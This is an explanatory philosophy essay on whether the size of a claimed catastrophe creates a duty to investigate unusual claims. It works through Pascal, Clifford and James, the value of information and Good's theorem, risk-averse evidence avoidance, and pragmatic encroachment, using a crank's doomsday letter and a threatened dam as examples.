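# Whether claimed catastrophic stakes create a duty to investigate unusual claims

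## What it means to have a duty to investigate a claim

The stakes argument holds that people ought to investigate a claim predicting catastrophe, as long as its probability is not negligible, because they would lose so much by ignoring it if it were true. "Stakes" here means how much worse things go if the claim is true and nobody acts on it. The argument matters most for unusual claims, which most informed people at the time regard as improbable or outside accepted views. AI extinction arguments, which conclude that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of killing all or nearly all humans, often rely on it. The usual reply, called the crank objection, is that anyone can demand a hearing for any claim by attaching an enormous catastrophe to it.

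Suppose a scientist receives two letters, each asking for an afternoon of the scientist's time. One is from a stranger who encloses forty pages of calculations, done at home, predicting that a resonance in the Earth's core will split the crust within ten years. The other is from a respected colleague who warns that AI may cause human extinction and encloses a reading list. The stakes are about equal, since everyone may die if either writer is right. Most scientists would throw away the stranger's letter but feel some inclination to look into the colleague's warning. If stakes alone created a duty to investigate, treating the letters differently would be a mistake.

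### Investigating, believing and acting

Investigating a claim means spending time or money to gather and weigh evidence about it, without yet believing it or acting on it. A scientist who reads the forty pages has not thereby accepted that the crust will split or agreed to pay for a shelter. The effort involved also varies widely. Checking whether the first equation has consistent units takes ten minutes, while rebuilding the stranger's model might take a year.

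Debating the stranger in public is separate from investigating the claim, and has the drawback of giving the claim an audience. Deferring to an expert is also separate. The scientist can ask a geophysicist colleague and adopt the answer, which takes a few minutes and is often sensible, though choosing whom to ask is itself a small investigation.

Philosophers disagree about how far, if at all, people must engage with opposing arguments. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, as reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jeremy Fantl rejects the "standard view" that people have an obligation to engage with counterarguments. He argues that, in standard situations, someone who knows a counterargument is misleading should not engage with it open-mindedly. On this view, a geophysicist who knows that the crust will hold would be excused, but a biologist who merely finds the letter absurd would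 have a weaker excuse.

### What kind of duty, and whose

A duty to investigate can rest on the investigator's own interests (a prudential duty), on what the investigator owes to others (a moral duty) or on what good thinking requires (an epistemic duty). Many philosophers deny that there is an epistemic duty to investigate. According to Flores and Woodard's *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, the orthodox position is that epistemic norms govern only how people respond to evidence they already have, and that whether to gather more is a practical or moral question. Brian Hedden, who defends this position, remarks that rationality does not require anyone to spend their remaining days reading Wikipedia.

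Flores and Woodard answer that people do criticise one another as thinkers for lazy or one-sided evidence-gathering, and that this criticism would make no sense unless epistemic norms applied to gathering evidence. They allow that other demands can override these norms, and that the duty may be imperfect, leaving people some discretion over how to meet it. Friedman, in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, calls norms of inquiry "zetetic norms" and asks how they relate to epistemic norms. The stakes argument can survive either outcome of this dispute, because the prospect of everyone dying gives people prudential and moral reasons to investigate, whether or not they also have epistemic ones.

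A moral duty to investigate usually derives from another duty. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, takes the idea of a derivative duty from the philosopher Holly Smith. For example, someone who must be at the airport at 9:30, and can only get there on time by leaving before 8:45, has a duty to leave before 8:45. Smith's main case is Claire, a manager who has to lay off one employee. Justice favours dismissing the less productive one, and Claire can either find out who that is or dismiss the most recent hire without checking. Smith argued that moral theories which tie duties to the agent's beliefs cannot explain why Claire should find out, since learning more only replaces a weaker duty with a stronger one. Swenson replies that the informed choice comes closer to the ideal of justice. On either account, Claire's duty to inquire depends on what she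 can do afterwards. If nothing the scientist could do would help save anyone, the scientist has no derivative duty to read the letter.

Philosophers also arrive at this duty by asking when ignorance excuses someone from blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who presses a button he thinks is a light switch, starts a treadmill and breaks Mary's arm. His ignorance may excuse him, but perhaps not if he had walked past a conspicuous warning sign. Smith calls such an earlier lapse a "benighting act". Throwing away a letter unread could be one, if the scientist had an obligation to read it. Some philosophers add that blame also requires awareness of doing wrong at the time.

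A person's motive for not investigating also matters. In *You Oughta Know*, Licon (2025) discusses people who avoid information because they expect it to change their conduct, such as a meat-eater who throws away pamphlets for fear that they will convince him. Licon argues that such people have a moral duty to acquire the knowledge if they can get it and are aware that it would move them to act rightly. It is worse for a scientist to throw away a letter for fear of being persuaded than out of boredom.

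The scientist still needs a way to decide which letters to open. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), a duty to question all one's beliefs is poor advice, and a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, observes that nobody can know all the possible consequences of their actions, so culpable ignorance must have limits. The stakes argument is appealing because it offers a way to choose, which is to start with the claims that would be most harmful to ignore if true.

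A duty to investigate might fall on each person who receives a claim, or it might require only that someone investigate. Under the first kind of duty, every scientist who gets the stranger's letter would have to spend an afternoon on it, and the thousandth reader would add almost nothing. The second would take much less time overall. *Shared Epistemic Responsibility* starts from the example of two people who come across someone drowning in a lake, and argues that people can share duties about knowledge much as they share duties to rescue, and can share the blame when they fail. Schwenkenbecher (2022), in *How We Fail to Know*, adds that such duties concern other people's knowledge as well as one's own. On this view, the scientist might fulfill the duty by forwarding the forty pages to a seismologist, or by finding out whether a seismologist has already read them.

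### Credence, evidence and expected value

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks three to one against is fair odds for a bet on rain tomorrow has a 25 per cent credence that it will rain. The prior is the person's credence before they get new evidence, in this case by looking at the evening sky.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should move a credence. In its simplest form it uses odds:

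odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For example, if a smoke alarm sounds on 95 per cent of nights with a fire and 1 per cent of nights without one, the likelihood ratio is 95. If a fire breaks out on one night in a thousand, the alarm raises the odds of a fire from 1:999 to 95:999, a probability of about 9 per cent. There is probably no fire, even though the alarm is strong evidence of one, but a sensible person would still get up to check.

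A letter warning of catastrophe is also evidence, and its strength depends on who sent it. Strangers write to scientists about the end of the world whether or not it is coming, so one more such letter has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's mind. A careful colleague who seldom raises alarms is less likely to write if there is nothing to worry about, so a letter from that colleague is stronger evidence. How much stronger depends on how often careful people have been wrong about such dangers.

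Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5. It is worth buying at £3 but not at £8, at least for someone who cares only about the average result.

### Pascal, Clifford and James

In his famous wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that one should bet on God because belief might bring an infinite reward. He asks for less in another fragment of the same notes (194 in Brunschvicg's edition, 427 in Lafuma's), which appears in *Selections from Pascal's Pensées*. There he addresses people who do not know whether the soul is immortal and do not care to find out. He writes that being in doubt is a great evil, but that the doubter has at the very least "an indispensable duty to seek". He has only compassion for people who search and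 fail, but the indifferent make him angry. He says this anger comes from "principles of human interest and self-love" and not from piety, which makes the duty primarily a prudential one.

In two shorter notes, Pascal uses the stakes to decide which questions need investigating. He approves of leaving Copernicus's opinion unexamined, but not the question of whether the soul is mortal, because all of life depends on the answer. He also imagines a man in a dungeon who does not know whether he has been sentenced and has one hour to find out, which is enough time to get the sentence repealed. Pascal thinks it would be unnatural for the man to spend that hour playing cards.

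The prisoner is an easy case because he has good reason to suspect he has been sentenced, can learn the truth within the hour and can act on what he learns. The stranger's letter may have none of these features. Pascal is also unclear about when a seeker may stop. He invites doubters to give his book some of the hours they now waste, since they "at least will not lose much", but he scolds people who read Scripture for a few hours, question a priest and then boast of having searched in vain.

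In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford made the duty to investigate a moral one. He describes a shipowner who doubts that his old, often-repaired emigrant ship is safe, talks himself out of his doubts to avoid paying for an overhaul, and collects the insurance when the ship sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Expected value explains much of this verdict. If the ship carries 300 people and has a 2 per cent chance of sinking, the owner is weighing an expected loss of six lives against the price of an inspection.

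Clifford argues that even a shipowner who felt certain his ship was safe would have to inspect it, because a man who cannot change his belief can still choose what to do. He adds that someone with a strong belief cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. He also says that a man too busy for the long study that certain questions need "should have no time to believe."

That reply forbids the busy scientist to hold an opinion about the Earth's core, but it does not require anyone to read forty pages. In a stricter version of Clifford's view, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen holds that it is always wrong to ignore evidence relevant to one's beliefs, or to dismiss it "in a facile way" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, 2010). On that version, anyone who believes that the crust will hold owes the stranger some attention. Even someone who avoids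 forming an opinion may still have to act. The shipowner must either let the ship sail or keep it in port, and Clifford accepts that people must often act on probabilities that do not justify belief.

The shipowner also differs from the scientist because his doubts came from the ship's known condition and he was the one sending it to sea. A company that builds advanced AI resembles the shipowner more closely than the scientist does.

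The American philosopher and psychologist William James replied to Clifford in 1896 with *The Will to Believe*, which defends believing without sufficient evidence under strict conditions. One condition is that the hypothesis be "live", meaning that it strikes the person as a real possibility. James measures liveness by willingness to act. Princeton course notes, also titled *The Will to Believe*, describe a live hypothesis as one that a person might seriously end up believing after looking into it. James's example of a dead hypothesis closely resembles the stranger's letter. He imagines the Mahdi, a redeemer awaited in Islamic tradition, writing to James's audience to offer infinite happiness to those who confess him, and asking them to weigh that against their finite sacrifice. James says the logic is Pascal's, but the offer would not move them because they feel no tendency at all to act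 on it.

This lets people dismiss the stranger's claim before considering the stakes. But whether a hypothesis is dead depends on who is considering it. James acknowledges that the Mahdi was a live possibility for other people, and that hypotheses are often dead to us because of prejudice, imitation and pressure from our own circle. He complains that few scientists would even look at the evidence for telepathy, and recalls a leading biologist who thought that scientists should band together to suppress it even if it were true. An unusual claim is dead to most informed people almost by definition. If deadness were a sufficient excuse for not investigating, it would excuse ignoring every warning that most experts dismissed but that turned out to be right.

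### The stakes argument and a crank's copy of it

The stakes argument has four premises:

1. If the claim is true and nobody acts on it, the loss will be catastrophic.
2. One's credence in the claim is not negligible.
3. Investigation is affordable and could change what one does.
4. One ought to investigate when the expected benefit of doing so exceeds the cost.

The conclusion is that one ought to investigate. Strictly, the first three premises must also be strong enough, taken together, to make the expected benefit larger than the cost. A rough estimate of that benefit multiplies the size of the loss by the credence, and then by the chance that, if the claim is true, looking into it would lead to the loss being averted. (Decision theorists call the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something the value of information.)

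The stranger can make an argument of the same form. The first premise holds because a split crust would kill everyone. The second holds because the scientist cannot honestly give the theory zero credence. Under Bayes' rule, a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so no evidence could correct the mistake if the theory were true. The third holds because the stranger asks for only one afternoon and proposes a remedy, deep drilling to relieve the stress. Suppose the scientist's credence is one in a million and, if the theory is true, the chance that the scientist's afternoon saves the world is also one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected benefit is 0.008 of a life. At forty remaining years per person, that is nearly four months of life in exchange for one afternoon.

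The calculation omits the harm of believing a false theory, and both of its probabilities are unverified. Still, its conclusion is hard to avoid by disputing the numbers. If the scientist lowers the credence to one in a billion, the benefit falls below three hours and the scientist can discard the letter. The stranger then writes again and counts among the victims the next thousand generations, who would never be born if the species died out. The benefit returns to about four months, although the evidence has not changed.

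According to the crank objection, this proves that the argument is flawed. A scientist who received ten such letters a week would spend every afternoon reading them, and the ten theories would probably contradict one another. But anyone who raises the objection has to say where the flaw is. Perhaps a chance should count as "not negligible" only above a fixed minimum, however large the claimed catastrophe. Perhaps the argument needs to account for the other letters that go unopened while the scientist reads this one. Or perhaps forty pages of amateur geophysics could not change what any sensible reader does. The strangeness of the claim can't be the flaw, because the colleague's letter also made an unusual claim.

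## When checking a claim is worth its cost

A scientist who will do the same thing whatever a forty-page theory contains gains nothing practical by reading it, even if the theory is true. Decision theorists start from this idea when they calculate the value of information, which is the most a person should give up to get that information before choosing.

Nobody knows what numbers to use for the stranger's letter, so suppose first that someone warns a town council that the old dam above the town will fail this winter. The council can lower the reservoir, which costs money and would prevent only some of the flood damage. It can also have the dam inspected before deciding whether to lower the reservoir.

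### The action threshold

Let p be the council's credence that the dam will fail, and L the loss if it fails while the reservoir is full. Lowering the reservoir costs C and averts a fraction a of the loss. The expected costs of the two choices are:

leave the reservoir full: pL

lower it: C + p(1 − a)L

Lowering the reservoir is better when C is less than paL, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/(aL). The ratio C/(aL) is the action threshold, the credence above which a precaution is worth its cost without further checking.

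Doctors use the same idea when they decide whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy, because it is so toxic. The threshold is low for malaria because L is large compared with C, and high for chemotherapy because C is large too.

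Suppose the flood would cause a loss of £10 million, and lowering the reservoir would cost £100,000 and halve that loss. Lowering it saves £5 million if the dam fails, so the threshold is £100,000/£5 million, or 2 per cent. A council should therefore lower the reservoir if its credence is 3 per cent, but not if it is 1 per cent. If lowering the reservoir saved less than it cost even when the dam failed, no credence would justify it and there would be no point in inspecting the dam.

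### What a perfect inspection is worth

Now suppose an engineer can find out for certain whether the dam will fail. After the inspection the council will lower the reservoir only if it needs to, so its expected cost is p[C + (1 − a)L]. The value of the inspection is the council's expected cost without it minus this amount.

Below the threshold, the council would have left the reservoir full, and the inspection is worth:

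pL − p[C + (1 − a)L] = p(aL − C)

Above the threshold, it would have lowered the reservoir, and the inspection is worth:

C + p(1 − a)L − p[C + (1 − a)L] = (1 − p)C

A sceptical council gains from the inspection if the engineer finds a danger the council would have ignored. If the council is worried and about to spend the 100, it gains from learning that the dam is sound, because it can then keep the money.

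At a credence of 0.1 per cent, the inspection is worth 0.001 × 4,900, or 4.9. At the 2 per cent threshold, where both formulas give the same answer, it is worth 98. At 20 per cent it is worth only 80, because the council will probably have to lower the reservoir anyway.

The person who gave the warning now adds that the flood would also reach a city downstream, which makes the loss a hundred times larger. Neither the condition of the dam nor the evidence about it has changed. But the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent, so a council with a credence of 0.1 per cent should now lower the reservoir without waiting for an inspection. The table gives the value of a perfect inspection before and after this addition.

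| Credence that the dam will fail | Value if the loss is 10,000 | Value if the loss is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9 | 99.9 |
| 2% | 98 | 98 |
| 20% | 80 | 80 |

Larger stakes make checking more valuable only until they justify taking the precaution without checking. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, the council reaches that point when the loss is 200,000. The inspection is then worth 99.9, and a larger loss would not raise its value. Checking is never worth more than (1 − p)C, which is less than the precaution's cost, C, so nobody should pay more to check a claim than the precaution would cost.

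The rough estimate that made the stranger's letter seem worth reading had no such ceiling, because it rested on the tacit assumption that a scientist who did not read the letter would do nothing, however large the stakes. Suppose the council makes the same assumption about itself when the loss is 1,000,000 and its credence is 0.1 per cent. A perfect inspection is then worth 499.9 compared with doing nothing. But lowering the reservoir without inspecting is worth 400, so checking adds only 99.9.

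This doesn't settle the crank objection. By claiming more victims, the stranger can push the threshold below the scientist's credence, and the same arithmetic then favours drilling into the Earth's core at once. That conclusion is more alarming than having to spend an afternoon reading, but it concerns whether to act. A larger catastrophe does not by itself make it worth spending more to find out whether the theory is true.

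The formula for credences above the threshold shows that believers also have a reason to check. Suppose lowering the reservoir would cost 2,000 instead of 100, because the town would lose its water supply for the summer. The threshold would then rise to 40 per cent. A council that is 60 per cent confident that the dam will fail should lower the reservoir if it has to choose now, but a perfect inspection would be worth 800 to it. The same inspection would be worth 3 to a council with a credence of 0.1 per cent. People who are convinced a catastrophe is coming and want drastic measures against it may therefore have more to gain from an investigation than people who doubt it.

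### When a fallible check is worth nothing

Real inspections are sometimes wrong. Suppose the council can only get a quick survey, which reports a fault in 80 per cent of dams that are about to fail and in 10 per cent of sound ones. A reported fault therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the council starts with a credence of 0.1 per cent, or odds of 1:999, the report raises the odds to 8:999, a credence of slightly under 0.8 per cent.

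If the survey finds a fault, the probability that the dam will fail is still below the 2 per cent threshold for the original loss of 10,000. The council should therefore leave the reservoir full whatever the survey finds, so the survey is worth nothing to it even if the surveyor works for free. A council that lowered the reservoir whenever the survey found a fault would lose about 6 on average, because it would do so for about 125 sound dams for every dam that was going to fail.

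The same survey would be useful to a more worried council with a credence of 2 per cent. It would be worth 68.6, not far short of the 98 for a perfect inspection. At 20 per cent it is again worth nothing, because a clean report would only reduce the council's credence to about 5 per cent, which is still high enough that the council should lower the reservoir. The survey is useful only at credences between about 0.25 and 8.4 per cent.

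Medicine has had names for these two limits since 1980. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a disease below the "test threshold" as too unlikely to justify testing or treatment, and one above the "treatment threshold" as likely enough to treat without testing. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, doctors can calculate both limits from the test's accuracy and the single threshold that would apply if there were no test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives an example from Uganda, where some patients with HIV are so likely to have tuberculosis that a negative result on Xpert, a diagnostic test, would not bring the probability below the treatment threshold. Their doctors should start treatment without waiting for the test.

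Higher stakes do not always make a poor check worthwhile. When the loss rises to 1,000,000, a council with a credence of 0.1 per cent should lower the reservoir unless something reassures it. A clean report from the quick survey reduces its credence to about 0.022 per cent, which is still just above the new threshold of 0.02 per cent, so the council should lower the reservoir whatever the survey finds. At the lower stakes, the survey was worthless to this council because even a bad report would not have raised its credence enough to justify lowering the reservoir. The survey has some value to this council only if the loss lies between about 25,000 and 900,000.

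A more accurate check helps more reliably. If the surveyor cut the rate of false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a reported fault would raise a credence of 0.1 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the survey would be worth 2.9 at the original stakes. In general, this council should change its mind about the reservoir only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio above about 20.

The council could also get there in stages, by ordering a second survey whenever the first reports a fault. If the two surveys make their mistakes independently, two reported faults would bring the credence to about 6 per cent. The first survey alone is worth nothing, but the pair is worth about 2.1 before subtracting fees, and the council would need the second only about one time in ten. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, compares such an investigation to a course of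 dental treatment, which can be worth starting even if some appointments make things worse, as long as the patient is likely to finish it.

The mistakes do have to be independent. Pettigrew discusses someone who locks a door, pulls the handle, and comes back a minute later to pull it again. The second pull will almost certainly have the same result as the first, so it can barely change how confident anyone is that the door is locked, though it may be worth doing if the stakes are very high and the door is close by. Similarly, a second letter from the same stranger would add little, and a seismologist's opinion of the first letter would be much more useful.

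This also gives a rule for when to stop investigating, which Pascal did not provide. On Pettigrew's account, someone who cares only about making a particular decision well should stop when none of the remaining checks would change that decision, or when those that might are too burdensome. They may sensibly abandon an investigation halfway if the checks prove more burdensome than expected or the decision proves less important. Beyond the stopping point, someone who wants the truth for its own sake can nearly always learn more, but the claimed catastrophe is no longer the reason to continue.

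### Good's theorem

The quick survey had no value for some councils, but its value was never negative for a council that used it properly. The British statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind in 1967, in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence to those based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that he never published.

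Good's theorem concerns a person who must choose between several acts and can first make an observation without giving anything up. The person updates on evidence by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, which is the average of how much they value each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. For such a person, observing before choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away, and a higher one unless the same act would be best whatever the observation revealed.

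The proof compares choosing now with looking first. Someone who chooses now must pick one act and keep it whatever the observation would have revealed, so the most they can expect is the highest average payoff of any single act. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each possible result, so they can expect the average of those best payoffs, which is never less than the highest average from a single act. The council can still ignore the engineer after getting the report, so having it cannot leave the council with a worse set of plans.

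The theorem is about expected value, and true evidence can still lead someone to a worse result. Pettigrew imagines a person who thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so the person would stay in. If they learn that it is not raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go out. If it is windy, they get 6 instead of 8. But checking for rain before deciding is still a good policy because it raises the expected value from 8 to about 9.3.

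Applying the theorem to warnings of catastrophe requires checking its assumptions, including that the observation doesn't change what the acts are worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who would rather not find out first who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. For a warning, the equivalent might be an investigation that frightens the public or draws attention to the claim. The formula for the council leaves out both of these harms.

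The person must also interpret the evidence correctly, and an example from Pettigrew shows why this matters when reading an advocate's case. A handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will answer a question about its colour truthfully, saying "rose or teal" if it is either of those and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The listener can bet on teal, winning 3 if right and losing 2 if wrong. Before asking, the listener should refuse the bet, because it loses a third of a unit on average. After either answer, a listener who takes the words at face value will think there is an even chance of teal and accept. The answers are true, but they lead this listener to always accept a bet that loses on average.

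A listener who knew how the owner chose the answers would not be misled, because they could infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief was ochre. Readers of a letter about the end of the world seldom know how its author decided what to include. If the stranger left out every calculation that counted against his claim, the forty pages could mislead a trusting reader even if each line is correct.

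### Costs and risk aversion

Most investigations have a cost, which we can account for by subtracting it from the value of the check. An inspection worth 4.9 is not worth doing if it costs 10. Pettigrew explains that this method works even if the cost depends on what the investigator finds. He also counts the best other use of the investigator's time as an opportunity cost. For a scientist with ten letters, the opportunity cost of investigating one includes whatever the other nine might contain.

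A less obvious exception concerns people who dislike risk. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that it is sometimes rational to decide without looking for more evidence, because the possible gains do not make up for the risk that the evidence will mislead. In expected utility theory, free evidence is always worth that risk, but Buchak has developed a theory that allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes.

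*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) explains how Buchak's theory differs from expected utility theory. In both, a person values an act by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In expected utility theory, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. In Buchak's theory, it is a function of that probability, and a cautious person might use the square. Squaring a probability makes it smaller, so possible improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more.

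Their example is a lottery with a hundred tickets. One option pays $1,000 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. Someone who squares the probabilities values the safe option at 1,000 and the risky one at about 990, assuming that money is all that matters, and so prefers the safe option. If this person learned that the ticket was among the first eleven, the risky option would look better. If it was one of the others, the two options would pay the same. Finding out which group the ticket is in therefore leads to the same payoffs as taking the risky option, so the person would rather not know.

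On Buchak's theory, the council too can have reason to refuse a free survey. If it squares its probabilities, it gives more weight to the flood, so its threshold for lowering the reservoir is a credence of about 1 per cent instead of 2. Suppose its credence is 4 per cent and someone offers it the quick survey for free. A clean report would lower its credence to about 0.9 per cent, and it would leave the reservoir full. There is a 0.8 per cent chance that the report will be clean and the dam will then fail. The council values lowering the reservoir at once at −492 and doing the survey first at about −495, so it should turn the survey down. A maximiser of expected utility in the same position would pay up to 47 for it.

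This exception applies only if the survey is fallible and the council cannot commit itself in advance to lowering the reservoir whatever the report. Even the cautious council would accept a perfect inspection, because that would leave it no worse off whatever the condition of the dam. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether this kind of caution is rational, but argue that if it is, avoiding evidence can be reasonable even for someone who cares only about having accurate credences. In one of their cases, a person with a credence of 65 per cent does better, by the person's own cautious standards, to keep it than to receive free evidence that would move it to either 60 or 70 per cent. Pettigrew describes a related exception for people who avoid options whose probabilities they do not know, an attitude many people have towards unusual claims.

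### Putting a price on research into catastrophes

These ideas are harder to apply to the end of civilisation than to a dam, because nobody agrees on L. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. To avoid choosing one, he ranks precautions by how much they reduce the annual probability of a global catastrophe per dollar spent. He treats every global catastrophe as an equal loss, so merely claiming that more people would die would not move a precaution up his ranking.

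Barrett's worked example has two precautions. One is to track asteroids and deflect any on course to hit the Earth, at a cost of $7.5 billion over thirty years. The other is to store a year's food for everyone alive, at a cost of $1.8 trillion. Deflection protects only against asteroids bright enough to see in advance. Stored food would also help people survive a dark comet impact or a nuclear war, to which he gives an annual probability between zero and 0.1 per cent.

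If the analysis leaves out nuclear war, tracking asteroids is about twenty times as cost-effective as storing food, with only a 0.1 per cent chance that this ranking is wrong. If it includes nuclear war, storing food is more cost-effective, with a 20 per cent chance that tracking asteroids is actually better. Perfect information about the risks and the precautions would be worth $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second. Someone who investigated only the asteroid claim would therefore choose a different precaution from someone who looked at several threats together, and would value further research much less.

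Barrett describes the model as notional, and stresses that the value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what research is worth. His method also cannot determine whether to buy any precaution at all, because that does depend on the size of the loss. Newberry, in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, more directly treats the benefit of searching for asteroids as the expected value of learning the results. He makes the estimate twice, once assuming that asteroids pose a real risk of human extinction and once assuming that they do not.

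Part of the uncertainty in Barrett's example is about the remedies, since he assumes that stored food would reduce the probability of a catastrophe by anything from 10 to 90 per cent. Investigating a claim can include asking how well a remedy would work. If a council already takes the threat to its dam seriously, it may be more useful to ask how much lowering the reservoir would help than whether the threat is real.

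### A conditional reason to investigate

The stakes argument's third premise, that investigation is within the investigator's means and could change what they do, needs as much support as the premise about the size of the catastrophe. It requires a check whose result could move the investigator's credence across the threshold for acting, and whose expected benefit exceeds the resources it uses. Whether such a check exists depends on the starting credence, how often the check gives the wrong answer, and what the investigator can do afterwards. The stakes matter because they help set the threshold.

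For most scientists, the stranger's letter fails this test at the original stakes. A biologist who reads all forty pages probably couldn't tell a correct model of the Earth's core from a plausible mistake, so finding no error would be weak evidence. A biologist who started with a very low credence in the theory would still be well short of any threshold for drilling. A seismologist might find a fatal error in ten minutes, but would have expected to find one and would do nothing differently afterwards. Reading the letter makes practical sense for a seismologist who thinks the theory has some small chance of surviving a first look and knows which colleagues to take it to if it does.

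The colleague's warning about AI deserves an afternoon if the reading list could change what the scientist works on, supports or refuses to do, and if the scientist could tell a good argument on the list from a bad one. The size of the claimed catastrophe doesn't settle whether to investigate in this case either.

People in different positions can also have different reasons to investigate the same warning. The council may need an engineer to inspect the dam because it has to decide whether to lower the reservoir and must protect its budget. A tourist who hears the same rumour can stay in the next valley for the price of a hotel room, and so has little reason to have the dam inspected first.

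## Whether high stakes change what may be dismissed without checking

A scientist may throw away the stranger's letter without calculating anything, simply because they think, "I know the Earth's crust isn't going to split." People don't usually check what they already know. If the scientist does know this, the fact that a split would kill everyone seems irrelevant.

Some philosophers would answer that the number of deaths could affect whether the scientist knows it. They defend pragmatic encroachment, the view that the practical stakes affect whether a person knows, or may rationally believe, something. On this view, the same evidence might be enough for knowledge when little depends on the answer, but not when a great deal does. This would help the stakes argument, because if the prospect of extinction meant that nobody knew a doomsday claim was false, nobody could dismiss the claim by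 saying they knew it was.

### The bank cases

Most discussions of pragmatic encroachment start from a pair of examples that Keith DeRose and Jason Stanley made famous. Hannah is driving home on a Friday afternoon with a cheque to pay in. The queue at the bank is long, and she remembers that the bank has opened on a Saturday before, so she drives home and plans to come back in the morning. In one version, little depends on when she pays in the cheque. In the other, she will miss a mortgage payment and face ruin unless the money is in her account by Sunday. Her evidence about the bank's opening hours is the same in both, but many philosophers find it natural to say that she knows the bank will be open in the first version and doesn't know it in the second.

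DeRose explains this with contextualism, the view that "know" changes its meaning with the conversation, so that speakers with more to lose hold people to a stricter standard. A scientist could then truly say "I know the crust will hold" at dinner, and truly deny knowing it the next morning before a committee on earthquakes, without having learned or forgotten anything. Stanley holds that the word keeps one meaning and that whether people know something depends on their own situation. He writes in *Precis of Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2007) that we often feel people in risky situations need to be in an especially good position to know something if the outcome depends on their belief. The scientist's knowledge would then depend on the decisions he or she faces, not on who is talking about the scientist.

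Both explanations assume that ordinary speakers share the philosophers' reaction to Hannah, and several researchers have tested this. In a 2012 experiment by the philosopher Ángel Pinillos, participants read about a student who has written a short paper and wants it to have no typos. In the low-stakes version, the paper is a rough draft and a few typos won't matter. In the high-stakes version, the student won't get the top grade he needs to keep his scholarship if there is even one typo. Pinillos asked how many times the student would have to proofread the paper before he knew it had no typos. The median answer was two at low stakes and five at high stakes.

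This apparent encroachment may partly reflect how careful people think the student ought to be, since the question asks how often he has to proofread. A sensible student with a scholarship at risk might read the paper twice more after he already knew it was clean. A cleaner test keeps the evidence the same and asks only whether the character knows. Rose and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, did this with versions of the bank case in several countries and found that stakes made little difference to whether people attributed knowledge. *Are Folks Purists or Pragmatic Encroachers?* reviews the experiments and concludes that they have not consistently found an effect. People seem to agree that someone with more to lose should check more, but they don't reliably agree that such a person knows less.

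### Knowing something and acting on it

Another argument for encroachment relies on the principle that someone who knows something may act as if it is true, and doesn't depend on how people use the word "know". Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a principle of this kind, and John Hawthorne and Stanley defend a similar one. Fantl also argues against open-minded engagement with misleading arguments.

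Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, sets out Fantl and McGrath's main example. Jeremy is at a station in Boston and idly asks a man whether the next train makes all the small stops. The man says yes, because someone told him so when he bought his ticket. Matt overhears this. He urgently needs to get to Foxboro, one of the small stops. Jeremy may act as if the train stops there, but Matt should find out for himself before boarding. By the principle that people may act on what they know, Matt therefore doesn't know that the train stops at Foxboro. If Jeremy does know, and their evidence is equally good, the difference must come from what each has at stake.

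For the town council with the old dam, this principle adds nothing to what the value of information already tells us about whether to inspect. At a credence of 0.1 per cent and the original stakes, the council shouldn't pay £10,000 for a perfect inspection. It may act as if the dam is sound, and the principle allows that it knows that it is. If the flood would also reach the city downstream, the inspection is worth the fee. The council may then no longer act as if the dam is sound and so, by the principle, doesn't know that it is. In both cases, we had to work out what the council should do before we could find out whether it knows the dam is sound.

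By the same reasoning, the threat of extinction would take away someone's ordinary knowledge that a doomsday claim is false only if the remaining chance that the claim is true ought to change what that person does. A biologist who can't tell good geophysics from bad, and has no say over any drilling, should carry on as before whether the chance is one in a million or zero, so the biologist can still know that the crust will hold. A minister deciding whether to fund emergency drilling might not know this on the same evidence, although the catastrophe would be equally large for both.

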